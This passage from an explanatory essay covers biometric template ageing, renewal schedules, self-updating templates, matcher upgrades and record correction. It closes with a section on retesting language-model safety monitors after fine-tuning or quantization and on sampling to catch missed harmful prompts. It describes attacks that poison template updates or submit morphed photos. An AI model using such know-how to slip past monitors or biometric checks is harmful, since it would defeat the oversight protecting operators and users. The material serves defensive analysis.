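because a normal variable falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean 0.1% of the time. With the example numbers, t is about 5.3 years. For someone whose face changes twice as fast, it is about 2.6 years. The table shows what happens to both people under a single schedule.

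| Interval for everyone | False non-match rate at the end, typical person | The same, for someone who changes twice as fast | Enrolments in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 0.03% | 0.09% | 16 |
| 5 years | 0.09% | 0.6% | 8 |
| 10 years | 0.6% | 10.6% | 4 |

A photograph renewal schedule that suits the typical person leads to many more errors for people whose appearance changes quickly, and the gap widens as the interval grows. If one person in ten changes twice as fast as the rest, that tenth accounts for about two-thirds of the false rejections when photographs are ten years old. Halving the interval for everyone would protect them, but the other nine in ten would then renew twice as often as they need to.

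An agency could instead invite people to renew when their own scores fall, but single scores are noisy. If the example's spread of 0.08 is all day-to-day noise, the average of four scores still has a standard error of 0.04, which equals four years of drift. This approach would work for a phone that its owner unlocks fifty times a day, but not for a passport gate that a person uses once a year.

The interval also depends heavily on the matcher. In the example, raising the threshold by 0.05 shortens the interval from 5.3 years to about three months, while software that raises everyone's genuine scores by 0.05 lengthens it to 10.3 years.

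Renewal costs money and labour. A first passport book and card, ordered together, cost $195 for an adult and $150 for a child, according to the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Passports & International Travel* (2025). That is $19.50 for each year of an adult's passport and $30 for each year of a child's. Scheduled re-enrolment is also expensive because an operator has to make sure that the right person is enrolling, according to *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2013).

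Each renewal is an opportunity for fraud if no operator takes the photograph. Grother warns that in countries which accept photographs from applicants, an applicant can submit a morph of two faces. Software that examines only the submitted photograph can detect morphs from a generator it was trained on, but it does not generalise to new morphing methods. Comparing the photograph with a live picture works more generally, but requires the applicant to appear in front of a camera. Halving the renewal interval while still accepting photographs by post would double the number of chances to submit a morph.

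For systems that recognize people by their typing, Parkinson and colleagues recommend scheduled re-enrolment. Their results suggest that the choice of matcher deserves at least as much attention, since the transformer made fewer errors after seven weeks than the recurrent network did in the week of enrolment. Even weekly re-enrolment would leave the transformer with an error rate of about 18%.

### Templates that update themselves

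Template updating collects fresh references without appointments. When a system accepts a query, it compares the score with a second threshold, which may be stricter, to decide whether to update. If the query passes, the system adds the new template to the person's stored set or uses it to replace an older one.

Apple's *Facial matching security* describes how Face ID updates its stored face data. After a successful match, the phone may keep the new template for a limited number of further matches. If the phone narrowly fails to recognise a face and the user immediately enters the passcode, it captures the face again and adds the result to the enrolled data. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or when the user stops matching against it.

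If the phone rejects a face and the user then enters the correct passcode, the phone can learn from that face. A system without such independent evidence can learn only from faces it already recognises, so it can adapt to a growing beard but not to a sudden change from surgery. The passcode also creates a weakness, because a teenager who resembles a parent and knows the parent's passcode could apparently get their own face added.

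Giot and colleagues measured the trade-off between missing genuine samples and absorbing other people's. In their main dataset, 51 people typed the same password 50 times in each of eight sessions. The system enrolled everyone from the first session and updated itself during the other seven. The researchers mixed in impostors' samples, which made up 30% to 80% of all attempts.

| Update threshold | Genuine samples missed | Impostor samples absorbed | Error rate compared with no updating |
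|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | At least 84% | Under 0.1% | Slightly lower |
| Permissive | Under 26% | Under 10% when impostors made up 30% to 50% of attempts, and a growing share in heavier attacks | Much lower, but with a smaller gain in heavier attacks |

The strict setting was safe mainly because it hardly updated anything. The permissive setting is less dangerous than it looks, because impostors rarely make half of all attempts on a real system. If they did, and the setting absorbed 10% of impostors' samples and 74% of genuine ones, 12% of the new samples would belong to the wrong person. If impostors made 1% of attempts, the share would be only about 0.14%.

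Even one wrong sample can matter when a system uses the best match among a person's stored templates. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a woman's sister usually scores 0.45 against the woman's template. If one picture of the sister scores 0.52, the system stores it as the woman's. After that, it compares the sister with a picture of herself, and she scores about 0.80. *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (2019) treats a small limit on stored templates as an advantage, since it reduces the chance of adding an impostor's picture.

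Choosing which pictures to keep made a large difference in a trial reported in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2020). The trial used pictures of 46 people who had photographed themselves daily, for periods from under a year to twelve years. The system started with each person's first five pictures and processed the rest in nine batches, updating on one batch and testing on the next. Plain updating added every picture that passed the threshold. Selective updating kept only the five pictures closest to the average of those accepted.

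| Face representation | First batch, before updating | Later batches, no updating | Later batches, plain updating | Later batches, selective updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, 128 numbers | 3.51% | 2.54% | 2.70% | 0.62% |
| FaceNet, 512 numbers | 17.99% | 15.78% | 16.58% | 8.94% |
| Older hand-designed features | 19.78% | 16.50% | 18.28% | 7.12% |

The figures are equal error rates. Plain updating was no better than leaving the templates unchanged, and other people's pictures made up a growing share of the stored sets. Selective updating helped with all three representations, but probably not by correcting for ageing. Without any updates, the average error was lower in the later batches than in the first, which gives little sign of ageing. A person's first five daily pictures are likely to resemble one another, so five typical pictures chosen from a longer period make a better reference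 at any age.

Orrù and colleagues also conclude that selective updating is better than having a human operator. They represented the operator by choosing at random among pictures the system had already accepted. A real operator who asked for identification could reject the impostors, so the trial does not support that conclusion.

A newer proposal, *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (Huang and Xiang, 2026), always keeps each person's original template and stores up to 30 more, dropping the oldest addition when the set is full. On faces turned by 45 degrees, the share of searches that ranked the right person first rose from 71.2% to 94.5%. When the system could also drop the original, accuracy gradually fell back. But Huang and Xiang simulated the turned faces by altering templates, and they did not measure how many impostors' samples the system stored. Their rule stores an accepted sample only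 if it differs noticeably from those already stored, so it would store nearly every impostor's sample that the system accepted. Keeping the original template would not then keep the impostor out, because the impostor would match the newly stored sample.

Attackers can also exploit updating. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, showed that an attacker with access to the sensor could steer a series of updates until the system accepted both the attacker and the owner. The owner would notice nothing because their own face would still work. The researchers also built a detector that looks for updates moving steadily in one direction. It caught more than 99% of attacks after two false samples. But at the setting where it misses malicious updates and rejects honest ones at equal rates, it rejects 7% to 14% of honest updates. Ageing and a growing beard are steady changes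 too, so some of the people who most need updates may have theirs rejected.

Apple discards face images as soon as the phone has calculated a template. This protects the owner's privacy, but nobody can then check the pictures to see whose faces the phone has added.

### New software for old photographs

Grother advises operators to "Do tech refresh!", meaning to replace old algorithms regularly. His example is a pair of John Lennon photographs that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match. With one of those algorithms, nearly half of all pairs of photographs of different people would have scored at least as high as the Lennon pair, and with the other, about one in 500 would have. With the algorithms from 2024 and 2025, fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would have scored that high.

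One pair of photographs cannot establish a rate, and Lennon's face is so widely published that the newer networks may have been trained on it. The longer 99% period on the Florida archive is better evidence, because only the software changed. Replacing the face matcher has therefore done what a renewal campaign would do, without requiring new photographs.

This works only if the operator has kept the photographs. A template has meaning only for the network that produced it. Suppose that a second network gives the same templates as the first, except that it rotates them all by Q. For any two pictures with templates x and y,

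(Qx) · (Qy) = x · y,

so both networks give identical scores and are equally accurate. But comparing an old template x with a new one Qy gives x · (Qy), which can be almost anything.

Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025), in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, found this kind of incompatibility in real networks. They trained ten copies of the same network on the same data with the same settings, and the copies were almost equally accurate. But when templates came from different copies, two pictures of one person typically scored lower than pictures of two different people do within a single copy. The researchers see this as a benefit, because an operator can make a stolen template worthless by moving the victim to another copy.

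*Incompatible face templates after DIS upgrade*, a support note from the face recognition company Innovatrics, explains that matching stops working when the templates come from different server versions. It recommends that operators store the face images so that the new version can generate new templates after an upgrade.

Data-protection advice is the opposite. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* in 2019. According to a summary by the industry body Eurosmart, *EDPB Guidelines on "video surveillance"*, organisations should delete raw data such as face images and make sure that the deletion is effective. A company that does so would lose less data in a breach, but it has to ask everyone to enrol again when it changes its software. A passport office avoids this problem because the passport's chip holds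 the photograph itself.

Several methods try to avoid both keeping images and enrolling everyone again:

- The phone can run the old and new networks side by side. Biometric Update's *Apple patents for a secure transition of enrolling biometric templates* describes a patent in which the old network keeps unlocking the phone while the new one runs in the background until it performs well enough to take over. If the new network learns from the faces that the old one accepts, it will also inherit any wrong person the old one had absorbed.
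- The developer can train the new network to produce templates that are comparable with the old ones. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods force a close match with the old templates. If the old network could not tell two people apart, this pulls the new one towards the same confusion, so the paper loosens the constraint.
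- The operator can convert the stored templates. *PoTAS* (2026) describes one method that learns a map from old templates to new ones and applies it to the whole database before the new software answers any searches. *PoTAS* offers an alternative for databases that contain both kinds during an upgrade, and reports better average results at the start of the upgrade.

Converting an old face template cannot restore details that the old network discarded. If the template did not record the features that stay stable as a face ages, the converted one will lack them too, and the operator loses part of the benefit of upgrading. Upgrading also makes old score logs hard to compare with new ones and requires a new threshold, tested on the people who use the system.

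### Correcting a record

For government records, the best-supported remedy is for officials to check a second source before they act. In St. Louis County, checking passport data removed most of the flagged names from Missouri's list without any voter having to reply to a letter. The second source has to be independent, because a database that copied its citizenship field from Social Security would contain the same error.

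Notice and a chance to reply depend on the affected person responding, and Denton County's letters left the status of most of its flagged voters unclear. In the earlier example of 100 flagged voters, about seven of the 22 citizens lost their registration because they did not reply in time. If a second source first clears 80% of the citizens, only four or five receive letters, and one or two lose their registration. To get the same result with letters alone, the county would have to cut the share who do not reply from 33% to about 7%. The figures in this example are invented, and an election office most needs to measure the actual reply rate among wrongly flagged citizens.

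Checking a second source reduces privacy, because officials have to link databases that different agencies collected for different purposes. That was a central issue in the court case about SAVE. A correction also has to reach the original record or a list of people already cleared, or the next search will repeat the error.

People whose faces a machine never accepts need a route that does not depend on the machine. Staffing it takes more labour when the reference photographs are older. At a gate with 20,000 genuine travellers a day, a false non-match rate of 0.6% sends 120 of them to an officer, which is six hours of work a day if each check takes three minutes. In the drift model, the rate for twenty-year-old photographs is 10.6%, which would require 106 hours a day. The manual desk can also attract impostors who expect an officer to be easier to deceive than the software, so its checks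 need to be at least as strong as the gate's.

### Retesting monitors and replacing test questions

A monitor needs retesting when its model changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. Duan recommends retesting after any fine-tuning, including small adapters, and spot checks after quantization, which caused large drops in up to 3.3% of test cells, depending on the method. A monitor that fails would go through repairs in order of increasing effort: realignment without labels, recalibrated scores, a small new classifier trained on a few labels, and finally full retraining. Realignment was enough for every stale probe in Duan's tests, so they don't show how well the later repairs work when realignment fails.

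Duan also suggests using predictions to decide which monitors to test first. When only 30% of them could be retested, this method found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing. But about 43% of test cells had large drops after LoRA fine-tuning, so even a perfect predictor would miss three in ten of the large drops under that limit. Duan therefore treats prediction as a way to set priorities, not as a substitute for measurement. For linear probes with a stored set of labelled prompts, retesting all of them takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip any.

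Stored prompts can show the effect of a new model, but not of new users or new slang. To measure those effects, somebody has to label recent cases, and how many depends on which error the operator wants to find. False alarms are easy to measure. If an update raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 9.5%, as one Mistral update roughly did, 100 recent harmless prompts would produce nine or ten alarms instead of one.

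Missed detections take much more labelling to measure because harmful prompts are rare. About 20 harmful prompts would usually be enough to notice a fall in detections from 74% to 37%. But if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 20,000 prompts to include 20 harmful ones. Labelling all 20,000 at 30 seconds each takes about 167 hours.

An operator can save labour by concentrating on prompts that score just below the threshold. Suppose a monitor misses 250 harmful prompts in a million, and 200 of them are among the 20,000 prompts closest to the threshold. Labelling 1,000 of those 20,000 would find about ten, while labelling 1,000 of all the unflagged prompts would most likely find none. But the focused sample would miss the other 50, and a badly outdated monitor may give most new attacks very low scores, so a small random sample is still worth having. Both methods require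 staff to read users' messages, which reduces users' privacy.

Developers can keep test questions private to prevent them from leaking into training data, or they can replace the questions regularly. Keeping questions private makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Outside critics could challenge the prime-number test of GPT-4, for example, because they knew that all 500 numbers were prime. Privacy is also hard to maintain, since sending questions to a company's model reveals them to the company.

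Replacing the questions makes long-term comparisons less precise. Suppose that a developer writes a new test for each release and runs the previous model on it as well. If each comparison has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of a comparison across k releases is

2 × √k points.

After nine releases it is 6 points, which could hide a real decline in safety. Keeping some old questions unchanged would allow a direct comparison, but later models may have been trained on them.
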